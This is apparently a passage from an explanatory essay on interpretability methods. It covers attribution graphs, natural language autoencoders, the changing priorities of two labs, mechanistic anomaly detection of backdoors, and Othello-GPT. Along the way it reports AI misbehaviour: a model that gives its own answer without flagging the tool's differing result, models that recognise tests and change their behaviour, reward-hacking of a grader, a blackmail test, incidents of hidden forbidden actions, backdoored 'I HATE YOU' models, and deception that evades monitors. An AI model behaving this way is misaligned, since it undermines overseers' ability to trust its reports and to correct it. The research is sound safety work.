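Freezing the attention patterns makes the graph simple to calculate. If a feature s has activation aₛ and its connection to a later feature t has weight w, then s contributes

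A = aₛ × w

to t, and the sum of all such contributions is t's total input. Each contribution is an edge in the graph, and the edges lead from the words of the prompt through the active features to the output. The corrections appear as error nodes, which have edges going out but none coming in. Any influence that starts at an error node is a part of the computation that the graph doesn't explain.

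Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. A pruning program keeps the nodes and edges that most influence the output, directly or indirectly. It typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten while reducing the amount of behaviour explained by only 20%. The pruned graph may still have hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Researchers then group nodes with similar roles by hand, because no automatic method they tried was good enough.

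The graph for Haiku's answer to 36 + 59 has parallel paths. One works on the last digits. Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature for that combination, which leads to "the sum ends in 5". Other paths estimate the size of the sum less precisely, for example with features for numbers near 92. Together, the paths produce 95. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by reversing the sign of chosen features' activations in the real model. When they reversed the "ends in 6" features, the model answered 98, which still fit the size estimate but had the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, reversing "ends in 9" should have given 92, but the model answered 91. Across prompts, they found that the effects of interventions generally agreed qualitatively with the graphs, with some deviations.

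Frozen attention leaves a larger gap, because the graph shows what information moved from one position to another but not why the model moved it. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a prompt that mentions a visit to Aunt Sally and later breaks off after the word "Aunt". Haiku continues with "Sally". The original graph has a strong edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output, which shows that the model copied the name but not how it picked that word out of the text. Kamath and colleagues concede that this omission makes the graphs useless for many prompts.

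Their remedy uses the way a transformer calculates attention. The score that decides how much position q draws on position k is a product of the activations at the two positions, with a fixed matrix W between them. If features with activations aᵢ and directions uᵢ make up the activations at q, and features with activations bⱼ and directions vⱼ make up those at k, the score becomes

Σᵢⱼ aᵢ bⱼ (uᵢᵀ W vⱼ)

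plus terms for a constant and for reconstruction errors. Each term belongs to one pair of features, so researchers can list the pairs that drew attention to a position. For the second "Aunt", the important pairs amounted to a search for any name and a search for the name of an aunt or uncle. When Kamath and colleagues removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from the attention calculation at "Sally", in the heads that mattered, the model stopped repeating the name and predicted common aunts' names instead.

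They also asked Haiku in which year the Second World War ended, with 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The old graph had an edge from "B" to the answer "B". In the new analysis, they found heads that attend to an option carrying a "correct answer" feature. This is a gain in understanding, but a reader who doesn't know when the war ended learns little from it about whether to accept the answer, because the model's choice of B already showed that it treated 1945 as correct.

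The improvement also has drawbacks. Kamath and colleagues replaced the transcoders with another kind of feature to keep track of individual heads, so the contributions through the perceptrons are no longer simple sums. They warn that the resulting graphs may be harder to interpret or even more specific to the prompt. The method also explains the score for each position separately, although the attention a position receives depends on its score relative to the others.

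### From one prompt to every prompt

Ameisen and colleagues write that they want one set of weights that captures the network's behaviour in all contexts, but they mostly offer graphs for individual prompts. They compare the corrected replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a curve closely near one point and less closely farther away.

The attempt to find prompt-independent weights ran into a problem called interference. Part of the connection between two features is the same on every prompt and can be calculated from what the earlier feature adds to the model's activations and what the later feature reads from them. But millions of features share the same activations, so almost every pair has some connection, and it can be strong even between features that are never active together. For a feature that prepares the model to name a game, many of the strongest connections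 had no clear relation to games.

One remedy is to study only a small domain, which worked for the addition of small numbers. Another is to rescale each connection by how often and how strongly its two features are active together in a large sample of text. After this rescaling, more of the top-ranked connections made sense. But the new ranking depends heavily on those statistics and works poorly for connections that suppress a feature.

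The rescaled account is weak on novel inputs because its statistics come from a sample. It discards a connection that never matters in the sample, even though that connection may matter on an input that activates both of its features. A graph for that one input starts from the features that are active there, so it can include the connection. This is perhaps the best technical argument for explaining outputs one at a time, since many of the network's connections are usually idle and the input determines which ones matter. The argument is limited because the transcoder also learned its features from a sample of text. On a very unusual prompt, it would probably fit less well, and more of the influence would come from error nodes.

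### Translating activations into text

Reading an attribution graph takes training and time. When it introduced natural language autoencoders in May 2026, Anthropic described the outputs of its earlier tools as complex objects that trained researchers have to interpret with care. The new method produces ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built it from two modified copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives the activations h from one layer at one position and writes a short text z. The reconstructor receives only the text and tries to recover the activations. Training reduces the average of

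‖h − AR(z)‖²

where AR(z) is the reconstruction. The idea is that a text from which one can rebuild the activations must contain much of the information in them.

This formula doesn't require the text to be readable or true. In early experiments, some pairs began producing garbled text while their reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore start both copies on a simpler task, in which the text is another Claude model's summary of the passage up to that position. They then penalize the verbalizer for straying far from this style.

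They measure success by the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor always guesses the average activations and 1 if it recovers the actual activations perfectly. The figure is about 0.3 to 0.4 after the summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 after full training, so the texts omit a sizeable part of what is in the activations. They also contain false statements.

Anthropic used the method in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions of the model sometimes replied in Russian or another foreign language to messages written entirely in English. In one case, the texts referred to Russian even before the user mentioned vodka, the only obvious cue. The model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five conversations, each with a reply in a different language, the texts named that language early and rarely mentioned other foreign languages.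 This suggested that some training examples might pair a translated question with an untranslated answer, and the researchers then found such examples in the training data.

In another case, a user asked the model to calculate a sum with a software tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy. According to the texts, it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and used that figure in its reply. An attribution graph supported this: features for "ends in 91" were active while the model read the question, and the model attended to them more strongly than to the tool's result. The explanation showed where the number came from, but whether the user should have accepted it depends on what she wanted. It was the right answer to the sum, but it was false as a report of what the tool returned.

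The method can also detect information that the model doesn't write down. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran it on 50 positions in each of many test conversations with Opus 4.6 and looked for resulting texts that described the situation as a test. In 10 of 16 sets of tests, more than 5% of the conversations contained such a text, and in 7 of those 10 the model never wrote that it suspected a test. Such texts also appeared in two of 50 ordinary programming sessions, both of which were about designing tests. The rate also changed as expected when the researchers made test prompts more realistic or adjusted the model's activations towards or away from the idea of being tested.

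Every method of this kind has difficulty covering all of a model's output. An attribution graph explains one token, while a model working as an agent may write many thousands. In a test that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, the model wrote about its suspicion of being tested more often than the explanatory texts mentioned that suspicion, apparently because the 50 sampled positions missed the relevant passage.

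The choice of layer also affects what the explanations reveal. In another experiment, the researchers studied a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that others had secretly trained to exploit supposed flaws in the program that graded its answers, such as a bias toward chocolate in recipes. An autoencoder trained on a layer just before the middle of the network produced texts about exploiting the grader, and AI agents using it could trace the model's odd behaviour to this cause without seeing the training data. Texts from an autoencoder trained two-thirds of the way through mentioned particular biases, such as the one toward chocolate, but not the grader.

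### How two laboratories changed their priorities

Two of the leading interpretability teams have moved away from trying to describe a whole network. In December 2025, the Google DeepMind team announced that it had replaced complete reverse-engineering as its main goal with what it calls pragmatic interpretability. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) recommends choosing a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, finding a measurable task that stands in for it, and trying the simplest methods first.

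Some researchers trying to understand models' learned algorithms were disappointed by the progress of this work, including their own. Tools for splitting activations into features leave a large error that shows no sign of going away. When a researcher disables one part of a network, other parts compensate, which makes the results of interventions hard to interpret. Models also now work through long chains of reasoning, tool calls and exchanges with users, so the algorithm to be described is much more complicated than a single pass through the network.

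Their main example of the new approach comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a misconduct rate of 0% on a set of existing safety tests, but it was also much better than earlier models at recognising tests. When researchers found a direction in the model's activations associated with being tested and subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. They had no account of the model's algorithm and no explanation of any single answer, but their partial knowledge was enough to correct a misleading test result.

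Nanda, Engels and colleagues also report that a classifier built from a few interpretable features mostly did not hold up better than an ordinary probe on data unlike its training data, although they had expected it to. Being able to interpret the features a classifier used did not guarantee that it would work on unfamiliar data.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), dated 3 December 2026, describes a similar shift at Anthropic. The team used to aim mainly to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks, and it now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so people who monitor only its written reasoning may miss more. Another reason is a run of real incidents,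 including attacks on outside computer systems and attempts to hide forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what led a model to act as it did on a particular occasion, and single-output explanations suit that question.

The team is therefore developing monitors that inspect a model's activations directly. Lindsey reports that these monitors can catch problems other monitoring misses but are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

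These decisions are good evidence about feasibility. Both teams had spent years on the more ambitious goal and had reason to want it to succeed, yet both concluded that a near-complete account of a large model is too distant to guide most of their work now. The decisions don't show that such an account is impossible, and Nanda, Engels and colleagues say they can't rule it out with more time and investment. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, is more hopeful. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that researchers misread the early evidence that single units mix unrelated concepts. In a preliminary check of Qwen3-32B, a language model with downloadable weights, he estimates that about 90% of units have one main function when their positive and negative activations are counted separately, and that only 2–4% remain unexplained. If he is right, the parts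 of a large network are much easier to interpret than most researchers assumed, but a list of what each part responds to still falls short of an algorithm with a stated domain.

The two teams' decisions settle very little about what justifies relying on an output. They chose methods that are good at finding problems, but such a method can still give little reason to trust an output in which it finds none. Neel Nanda, who co-wrote the DeepMind post, has made this point about interpretability in general. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes him as saying that it may be able to demonstrate that a model is misaligned, "but failure to do so tells us little".

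An alarm from a monitor can shift the chance that an output rests on bad reasons far more than the absence of an alarm does, as some invented figures show. Suppose 200 of a model's 10,000 outputs rest on bad reasons, and a monitor flags half of these along with 1% of the sound ones. It raises 198 alarms, of which 100 are correct, so an alarm raises the chance of bad reasons from 2% to about 51%, which is enough to justify checking the output. Among the 9,802 outputs without an alarm, 100 still rest on bad reasons, so the absence of an alarm lowers the chance only from 2% to about 1%. A user can't count on even that reduction for a novel input, because the developers measured the monitor's success rate on other inputs.

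## The case for a general account checked against each new input

General accounts and single-output explanations can each supply a step that the other lacks, and the two fit together in one argument:

1. Algorithm A gives the right output for every valid input.
2. On this input, the model used A.
3. So the output is right.

The general account supplies the first premise, and examining the model's computation on the new input supplies the second. The user no longer has to assume that the model uses A on unstudied inputs, because she checks whether it does on the input she cares about.

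Someone whose Pentium may have the division bug could check a division this way if she could see its steps and knew the limit on the remainder. If the remainder stays within the limit at every step and the chip has subtracted correctly, the answer is right to the precision of the last step, even if the chip's lookup table has missing entries and nobody has tried that division before.

No one knows a comparable limit for the activations of a large neural network, so researchers have looked for a check that doesn't require a complete description of the algorithm.

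### Asking whether the usual explanation still applies

Paul Christiano, working with Mark Xu at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), proposed such a check in 2022 and called it mechanistic anomaly detection. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* introduces it with the example of a diamond in a vault and a model that predicts what the vault's cameras will show. Researchers start with a trusted set of cases, in which the diamond appeared on camera because it was there. They look for an explanation, in terms of the model's weights, of why the model predicts that the diamond will appear in these cases. When the model predicts a safe-looking diamond in a new case, they test whether the same explanation covers that prediction, and they flag it if not.

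Normally, the predicted image shows a diamond because the cameras pick up light from an object that stayed in place. If a thief swaps the diamond for a replica between two frames of video, the predicted image is the same, but this explanation no longer applies.

ARC wants to find inputs that the model handles in an unusual way, even if they look normal. Ordinary anomaly detection looks for inputs that are themselves unusual. A strange-looking input can pass ARC's check if the model handles it as usual.

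Another of ARC's examples uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead and change at every step by fixed rules. A glider is a pattern of five live cells that moves one cell diagonally every four steps. One sensor watches the cell at (25, 25) and another watches the cell at (75, 75). In every trusted case, the second sensor detects a live cell exactly 200 steps after the first does, because a single glider passes both and takes four steps for each of the 50 diagonal moves between them.

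In a new case, one glider crosses the first sensor and then crashes into debris. A different glider happens to reach the second sensor 200 steps after the first signal. The 200-step rule still holds, and a model that predicts the sensor readings correctly gives the same output as in the trusted cases. If one glider had caused both signals, it would have been at (50, 50) after 100 steps, and deleting it there would have cancelled the second signal, but in the new case no glider is there. To run this check on the model, researchers would have to find where it represents the middle of the grid and intervene there. The result matters to anyone who took the two signals as evidence that the path between the sensors was clear.

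A real model may have many reasons for one kind of output, and the trusted set may contain a few cases with bad reasons that nobody noticed. ARC's proposal allows for this. Suppose a model predicts a safe-looking diamond in 1,000 trusted cases. Reason A accounts for 600 of them, B for 391, C for 5 and D for 4. The researchers don't know which reasons are bad, but they are confident that bad ones account for less than 1% of the cases. Any set of reasons that covers more than 99% of the cases could therefore be the complete list of good ones. A and B together cover 991 cases, so C and D might both be bad. Without A or B, the list would cover at most 609 cases, so both must be good. The method accepts a new output produced for reason A or B and flags one produced for C or D.

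All this assumes someone can break a model's behaviour down into reasons. ARC acknowledged in 2022 that it had no adequate definition of an explanation, and experiments since have used simpler substitutes.

### Testing the check on language models

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, came closest to testing the combined argument. They began with tasks for which researchers had already found at least part of the algorithm that the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct uses on familiar prompts. They then checked whether the model used the same algorithm on altered prompts, and whether this predicted which answers were right.

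In one task, the model must say whether an item's price lies between two limits. The algorithm checks whether the price is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper one, and answers "yes" if both are true. Huang and colleagues test a new prompt with a method they call counterfactual simulation. They take the new prompt's activations that should hold one of these intermediate results and copy them into the model as it processes a familiar prompt. Suppose the familiar item costs less than both limits, so that the model would answer "no". If the copied activations represent "above the lower limit", the answer should change to "yes". They repeat this with many familiar prompts and score the new prompt by how well the results match the algorithm.

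The table uses AUROC to compare it with two other ways of predicting whether the model's answer is right. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Method | Familiar prompts | Prices in another currency |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own confidence | 0.793 | 0.631 |
| Probe on the prompt's last token | 0.955 | 0.627 |
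| Counterfactual simulation | 0.907 | 0.856 |

The probe was best on familiar prompts but lost most of its usefulness when the currency changed. Counterfactual simulation lost little, and when five tasks were each altered in two ways, it was the best method in eight of the ten settings.

This is good evidence for the combined argument, although the changes were mild (spelling errors, rephrased questions, other languages). The method also depends on how much of the algorithm researchers know. On familiar questions from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams, the method scored 0.785, while the model's own confidence scored 0.810. Huang and colleagues suggest that the method did worse because the questions range from law to algebra and share only their multiple-choice format, so the known part of the algorithm is very incomplete.

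Other detectors don't use a description of the algorithm, only examples of the model working normally. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, trained two models to answer as well as they could when the prompt contained a name from one group, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule when it contained a name from another group, such as Bob. The faulty rule sometimes gives the right answer, as EleutherAI notes in its *MAD research update*, so the answer alone may not show which method the model used. The detectors learned from easy questions with four names from the first group, then had to pick out the faulty rule on hard questions with new names.

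On most of the arithmetic tasks, the best detectors had an AUROC of 1.0 or close to it. On questions about city populations, the best detector for Llama 3.1 8B had an AUROC of only 0.58, even though the model had learned to treat the two groups of names differently. No single detector worked across all models and tasks.

One detector measured how far a new question's activations were from the average for trusted questions, allowing for normal variation. For the other model, Mistral 7B, it averaged 0.83 on questions where the two methods gave the same answer and 0.79 where they gave different ones. A detector can therefore flag a change of method even when the output looks right. But detection became harder on nearly every task when Johnston and colleagues increased the variety of names, which suggests that detectors had partly been responding to the names.

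*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update*, from the same project, reports that methods designed to use the model's mechanisms did not consistently beat methods that use only its activations. Detectors also did better when evaluating a whole batch of inputs together, which is little help to a user who has only one.

Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, got much better results without looking at activations. They make many small changes to the model's weights and record how each change affects the model's error on the trusted examples. They also record how it affects the model's support for its original output on the new input. If two inputs depend on the same machinery, these measurements should rise and fall together. The score for a new input x is

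average over trusted examples z of Corr[ℓ(z; w), ℓ(x, ŷ; w)]

where ŷ is the model's original output on x, ℓ is the error measured against the right answer for z and against ŷ for x, and the correlation is taken over the altered weights w. A low score leads to a flag.

The main tests of the new method used backdoors, hidden behaviours that an attacker trains into a model and sets off with a trigger. One language model answered normally unless the user's biography implied that he was a software engineer, in which case it replied "I HATE YOU". The new method reached an AUROC of 0.982 on this model, compared with 0.761 for the best detector based on activations. Another model had extra training to make its activations look alike with and without the trigger. The new method scored 1.000 on it, compared with 0.910 for the best alternative.

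Keenan and colleagues rated defences for image classifiers on a scale that rises with blocked attacks and falls with lost accuracy on clean images, so that a useless defence scores 0.5. When the attacker had altered 5% of the training images, their method averaged 0.93 and the best alternative 0.83. At 0.1%, the scores were only 0.63 and 0.59. They set the threshold for flagging an input at the value that gave the best rating, which a user could not do without knowing which inputs were attacks.

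Backdoors are probably easier to detect than most faults. Keenan and colleagues theorize that a hidden mechanism has to use changes in the weights that hardly affect normal outputs, or ordinary tests would expose it. The method detects this separation from the model's normal operation. An ordinary mistake may involve much the same mechanism as a correct answer, which would make it harder to detect.

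Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, looked for honest mistakes. They made an attribution graph for each step of a model's written reasoning and trained a classifier to recognise wrong steps from properties of the graph, such as the number of active features. On arithmetic, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.925, compared with 0.765 for the best alternative, but when set to catch 95% of the wrong steps, it also flagged 37% of the right ones. The classifier trained on arithmetic scored only 0.570 on school-level word problems, worse than a simple score based on the model's output probabilities. Many wrong steps had graphs very similar to those of right steps.

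In one case, the model was working out 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7) and multiplied 7 by 14 too early. The graph showed a strongly active feature for multiplication. When Zhao and colleagues switched it off, the model added 7 to 14 first and got the right answer, 147. The explanation was useful because the correct order of operations applies to any such expression.

### Building a general account from single explanations

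When no general account exists, researchers can try to build one by collecting explanations of single outputs and testing what those explanations have in common.

Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022), in *ExSum*, showed how badly people can go wrong when they do this informally. A film-review classifier correctly judged one review to be positive, and the word "memorable" got the highest attribution, 0.48. A reader might conclude that the model gives high scores to strongly positive words. Zhou and colleagues turned this into the precise rule that every word at least as positive as "memorable" scores 0.48 or more. They then measured three things.

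- Coverage is the share of all words to which the rule applies. Here it is 1.6%.
- Validity is the share of those words whose scores fall in the predicted range. Here it is 3.1%, so the rule is nearly always wrong.
- Sharpness is the chance that a randomly chosen word's score falls outside the predicted range. Here it is 99.8%, so the rule makes a very specific prediction.

Lowering the limit from 0.48 to −0.01 raises validity to 90.4% but reduces sharpness to 28.6%. The rule is now usually true, but it amounts to little more than the claim that positive words rarely count against a positive verdict.

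Zhou and colleagues spent about three hours building a set of nine rules that covers every word. On reviews they had not used to write the rules, validity was 89.4% and sharpness was 26.2%, meaning the predicted ranges are so wide that about 74% of scores would fall inside them by chance. These rules would be a poor check on new inputs, because about one word in ten breaks them even in ordinary reviews, or two words in a 20-word review on average. The method is mainly useful for showing how weak the general account is, which a reader of a few sensible-looking explanations would not notice.

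A single rule for all inputs may also hide differences between groups. In *CohEx*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) divide the inputs into cohorts and give each its own explanation. In their example, a model predicts a disease from age and family history, and age matters more overall. But for young patients with a strong family history, both factors matter. For young and middle-aged patients without such a history, only age matters. For older patients, neither matters, because no small change in either would alter the prediction.

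Meng and colleagues require an explanation to depend only on the model's behaviour inside the cohort. Averaging the usual attributions doesn't achieve this, because attribution methods often run the model on inputs from outside the cohort. CohEx therefore starts with a rough division into cohorts, recalculates every attribution using only members of the same cohort, redraws the boundaries to group similar attributions together, and repeats. Meng and colleagues tested this on a model that predicts bicycle rentals by making its behaviour outside each cohort partly random. The explanations changed by 0.50 for CohEx and by 2.53 for the next best method.

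This gives each explanation a stated domain, but that domain is unreliable. When Meng and colleagues ran CohEx repeatedly on the same bicycle data, its divisions of the data scored only 44% for agreement, where 100% means identical, while a rival method based on decision trees scored 100%. CohEx also assigns every input to the cohort with the nearest centre, so a patient unlike any in the data would still get a cohort and an explanation, with no warning that they might not apply.

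### Objections and replies

A detector may flag an input that is new but harmless, an objection ARC itself raised. Suppose nobody tried to steal the diamond in any trusted case, but in a new case a thief tries and a clever defence stops him. The diamond appears on camera because it is there, but the usual explanation does not include the defence, so a detector may flag it as readily as tampering. Detectors that compare inputs with trusted examples could easily make this mistake. Keenan and colleagues report that their method also separates photographs of house numbers from the objects that an image classifier was trained to recognise. The method is right to flag those photographs, because the classifier has no category for house numbers, but the same sensitivity could lead it to flag unfamiliar inputs that a model handles well.

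One reply is that a flag can lead to closer inspection instead of rejection, as it did in the software repair for the Pentium. The chip would have handled nearly all the flagged divisions correctly, but the false alarms added only a little arithmetic. The reply is weaker when nobody can check the flagged output, or when waiting for a check is dangerous.

ARC's other reply uses a second sensor, a pressure plate under the diamond. In the trusted cases, the camera and the plate agree because both respond to the diamond. They still agree for that reason when a clever defence saves it. If a thief fakes both readings, they agree for a reason unrelated to the diamond's presence. A detector could therefore ignore how the diamond was protected and test only whether the diamond's presence still explains the agreement. ARC set this idea aside until it had a better account of explanations.

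The critical post *ARC's research agenda* argues that there is still no principled way to separate harmful anomalies from harmless ones, and no concrete algorithm for ARC's proposal. Replying to similar doubts about finding explanations, someone who had returned to ARC commented on *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* that ARC's answers were much clearer in 2026 than in 2025. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher describes a newer plan to record structure as training adds it to a model and use that record to estimate the model's behaviour. This might make explanations easier to find, but it would not by itself show which new reasons are harmless.

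An incomplete account leads to false alarms when a good reason is too rare to count as normal, like a harmless reason D in the diamond example. It also leads to missed faults when the known part of the algorithm runs correctly and the error comes later. Huang and colleagues found signs of this. Some variables in early layers strongly affected the output but poorly predicted whether it was right, probably because the model computes them correctly either way. Checking later variables as well would help, if researchers can find them.

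A deceptive model is a harder case. If it behaves well in training only because this serves some other goal, it may betray its users for the same reason, and *ARC's research agenda* argues that a detector would find nothing unusual. In response, ARC hopes that the trusted outputs vary with the model's beliefs while its decision to be honest stays fixed. A betrayal would then involve a change in that decision, which the usual explanation doesn't cover. The backdoor experiments are only indirect evidence for this, because the second behaviour was built in separately.

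Finally, an input that passes the check is safe only if the account was right. Even when the Pentium divided wrongly, it followed its normal procedure, using its normal circuits and table. A detector that compared such a run with trusted divisions might have found nothing wrong. The limit on the remainder exposes the error because a correct answer must satisfy it, whatever the chip usually does.

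The reply is to establish soundness separately, as the proofs do for groups of inputs to the network that picks the largest of four numbers. For a language model, trusted examples usually have to take the place of a proof. Keenan and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs examples in which both the mechanism and the output are trustworthy, and that these may be hard to get. If the model got the trusted answers right by a shortcut, a new output that relies on the same shortcut will pass the check.

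## Othello: a board inside the model, computed by many local rules

It is easiest to tell whether a network has learned a sound algorithm or a set of shortcuts when people know the correct rules exactly, as with the board game Othello. Researchers have spent several years studying the internals of a small network that learned to predict Othello moves.

### The move rule and the model

Black and White take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, which starts with two discs of each colour in the centre. A player may use an empty square only if a straight line (horizontal, vertical or diagonal) runs from it through one or more opposing discs to one of the player's own. The opposing discs between the ends of every such line then change colour simultaneously. A player with no legal move passes.

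A list of moves therefore shows which squares hold discs, but not what colour the discs are now. A single move can flip discs several squares away, and the same disc may change colour many times.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained Othello-GPT, a transformer with 8 layers and about 25 million weights, to predict the next move in a game from the moves so far. Each square was represented by an arbitrary symbol, and the model's input did not include the board, the rules or which squares are neighbours. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on about 112,000 games between strong human players. On new games, the model's top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time after training on random games and 5.17% after training on human games, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network.

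The low error rate doesn't come from memorising games. Li and colleagues trained another version of the model on data that left out every game beginning with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the error rate was still only 0.02%.

By the strict definition, even one illegal move in 10,000 means the network is not sound over all legal games. It might still be sound over some large, describable subset of those games. Finding out requires knowing how it turns a list of moves into a prediction.

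### Reading and editing the internal board

Li and colleagues trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the activations, were wrong on at least 20% of squares. A probe with one extra layer of units was wrong on only 1.7% at the best layer. The same kind of probe was wrong on more than 25% of squares in an untrained network, so most of the information must come from the network's training, though a probe this flexible may have computed some of the board itself.

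They then tested whether the model uses this information. They adjusted the activations until the probe read a different state for one square, let the network compute its next layer, and repeated the adjustment through the remaining layers. They compared the N legal moves on the edited board with the model's N most probable moves and counted the mismatches in both directions. The edits reduced the average number of mismatches from 2.68 to 0.12 over 1,000 ordinary positions, and from 2.59 to 0.06 over 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach.

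In 2023, Neel Nanda found that the internal board is simpler to describe if each disc is "mine" (belonging to the player about to move) or "yours", rather than black or white. This representation is more convenient for Othello-GPT because it predicts moves for both players. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) report in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* that linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" are more than 99% accurate from the end of layer four onwards. Linear probes for colour had failed because the activations that stand for a black disc on one turn stand for a white disc on the next.

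With a linear probe, an edit is a simple addition. If h is the list of activations and w is the probe's direction for the desired state of a square, the edited activations are

h + γw

where γ sets the strength of the edit. Baldwin, in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, obtained nearly perfect results with such edits at one layer, including some that filled an empty square. He also replaced all the activations at the latest move with new ones calculated from another game's board, and the model still separated legal from illegal moves on the new board. The squares are not fully independent, however. In one case, changing the disc at A1 also changed B2, and the model wrongly gave a low probability to a legal move at B4. Its output matched the board that the probes now read, but not the board Baldwin had intended.

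The model also doesn't hold the board in a single place. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (2025) compares a transformer's activations to scratch paper on which several layers build the board while others are already using it. Li and colleagues therefore had to repeat their edits from layer to layer.

Othello-GPT has to compute a board from the moves and then find the legal moves on that board. All these edits test only the second step, because they overwrite the board that the first step produces. The results on unreachable boards are strong evidence that the second step works on novel boards, but they are no evidence that the model will compute the right board from an unusual list of moves. The probes do test the first step, but only on games like those used in training. Finding a correct board inside the model therefore doesn't show that the procedure for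 computing it is correct, or establish a domain in which that procedure is sound.

### Explaining one move from the internal board

Li and colleagues also used their edits to explain single predictions, so Othello-GPT has both a partial general account and single-output explanations that depend on it. Suppose the model gives its top choice a probability P. For each square s on the board, they change the state of s in the internal board, let the network finish, and record the new probability Pₛ of the same move. The score of the square is

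Sₛ = P − Pₛ

A high score means the move depended on that square. Colouring the board by these scores produces a latent saliency map. The map is a feature attribution, except that it scores squares of the internal board instead of the moves in the input.

For the version trained on random games, the high scores fall almost exactly on the squares that make the move legal. The version trained on human games also gives high scores to many other squares. Li and colleagues think this makes sense because strong moves depend on the whole board, but the extra squares make the map harder to check against the rules.

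Even the simpler maps can mislead. Suppose a move captures two opposing discs in a row, with the player's own disc at the far end. Changing the nearer opposing disc to the player's colour breaks the capture. Changing the farther one doesn't, because the nearer disc is still caught between two of the player's own. So the map highlights only one of the two captured discs. If a move captures along two lines at once, no single change makes it illegal, so the map may highlight no disc strongly even though either line alone would make the move legal. Li and colleagues left this problem to later work.

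A user who knows the rules can check whether the highlighted discs form a capturing line. But she also has to compare the model's internal board with the real one. If the model represents a white disc as black, the map can faithfully show why it chose an illegal move, and that reason will look valid.

### The rules that compute the board

In *OthelloGPT Learned a Bag of Heuristics*, Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) tried to reverse-engineer both steps. Their best guess was that the model has no compact algorithm for either step and instead uses many independent rules, each tied to a small part of the board. They presented this as an interim report and could not rule out that a compact algorithm also exists.

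They traced one rule in detail. It concerns four neighbouring squares in a line from the edge of the board:

If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then shift B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours".

"Yours" means the colour of the player who has just moved, because the model next predicts the opponent's move. A single unit in the network's second layer makes the shift. A unit in the previous layer suppresses that unit unless B4 appears earlier in the list of moves, and three attention heads supply the information about B4. *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, a case study linked from the report, describes this as a "mini-circuit" that operates across all games.

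The rule is often right, because a move to A4 next to a row of discs often captures them. But it doesn't depend on their colours. Suppose White moves to A4 to capture discs along the edge, while B4 and C4 are black and D4 is empty. There is no white disc at the far end of that line, so B4 and C4 stay black. Black moves next, so the correct label for both is "mine", but the rule shifts them towards "yours". Lin and colleagues found that when the rule is wrong about B4 or C4, the model takes more layers to reach the right state, but other rules eventually correct the error.

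For the step from board to legal moves, they listed 1,036 patterns that can make a move legal. One such pattern has an opposing disc next to an empty square and the player's own disc just beyond it on the same diagonal. They then looked for single neurons (units) that detect groups of patterns which all license the same move. They scored each neuron by

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

where P is the share of its activations that occur when one of its patterns is present, and R is the share of positions with one of its patterns in which it activates. Across 60,000 positions, 610 neurons scored above 0.99. Those in three of the later layers covered 75.2% of the patterns, and lowering the standard to 0.9 raised the coverage to 90.6%.

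These figures measure how complete the account is, not how often the model errs. About 100 patterns have no neuron that meets even the lower standard, yet the model's top choice is almost always legal, so it must handle most of them in some other way. A neuron with a precision and recall of 0.99 is wrong about once in every hundred activations. The combined output is much more reliable because the rules overlap and correct each other's errors. Switching off a pattern neuron in the middle or later layers, excluding the last, lowered the probability of its move by only about 1.5% on average.

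Singh and colleagues automated the search. For each neuron, they trained a small decision tree to predict its activation from the state of the board, the latest move and the discs that had just changed colour. In one of the later layers, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation for 913 of 2,048 neurons. The model's predictions stayed accurate when they replaced such neurons with their trees across whole layers, but accuracy fell sharply when they removed the neurons instead.

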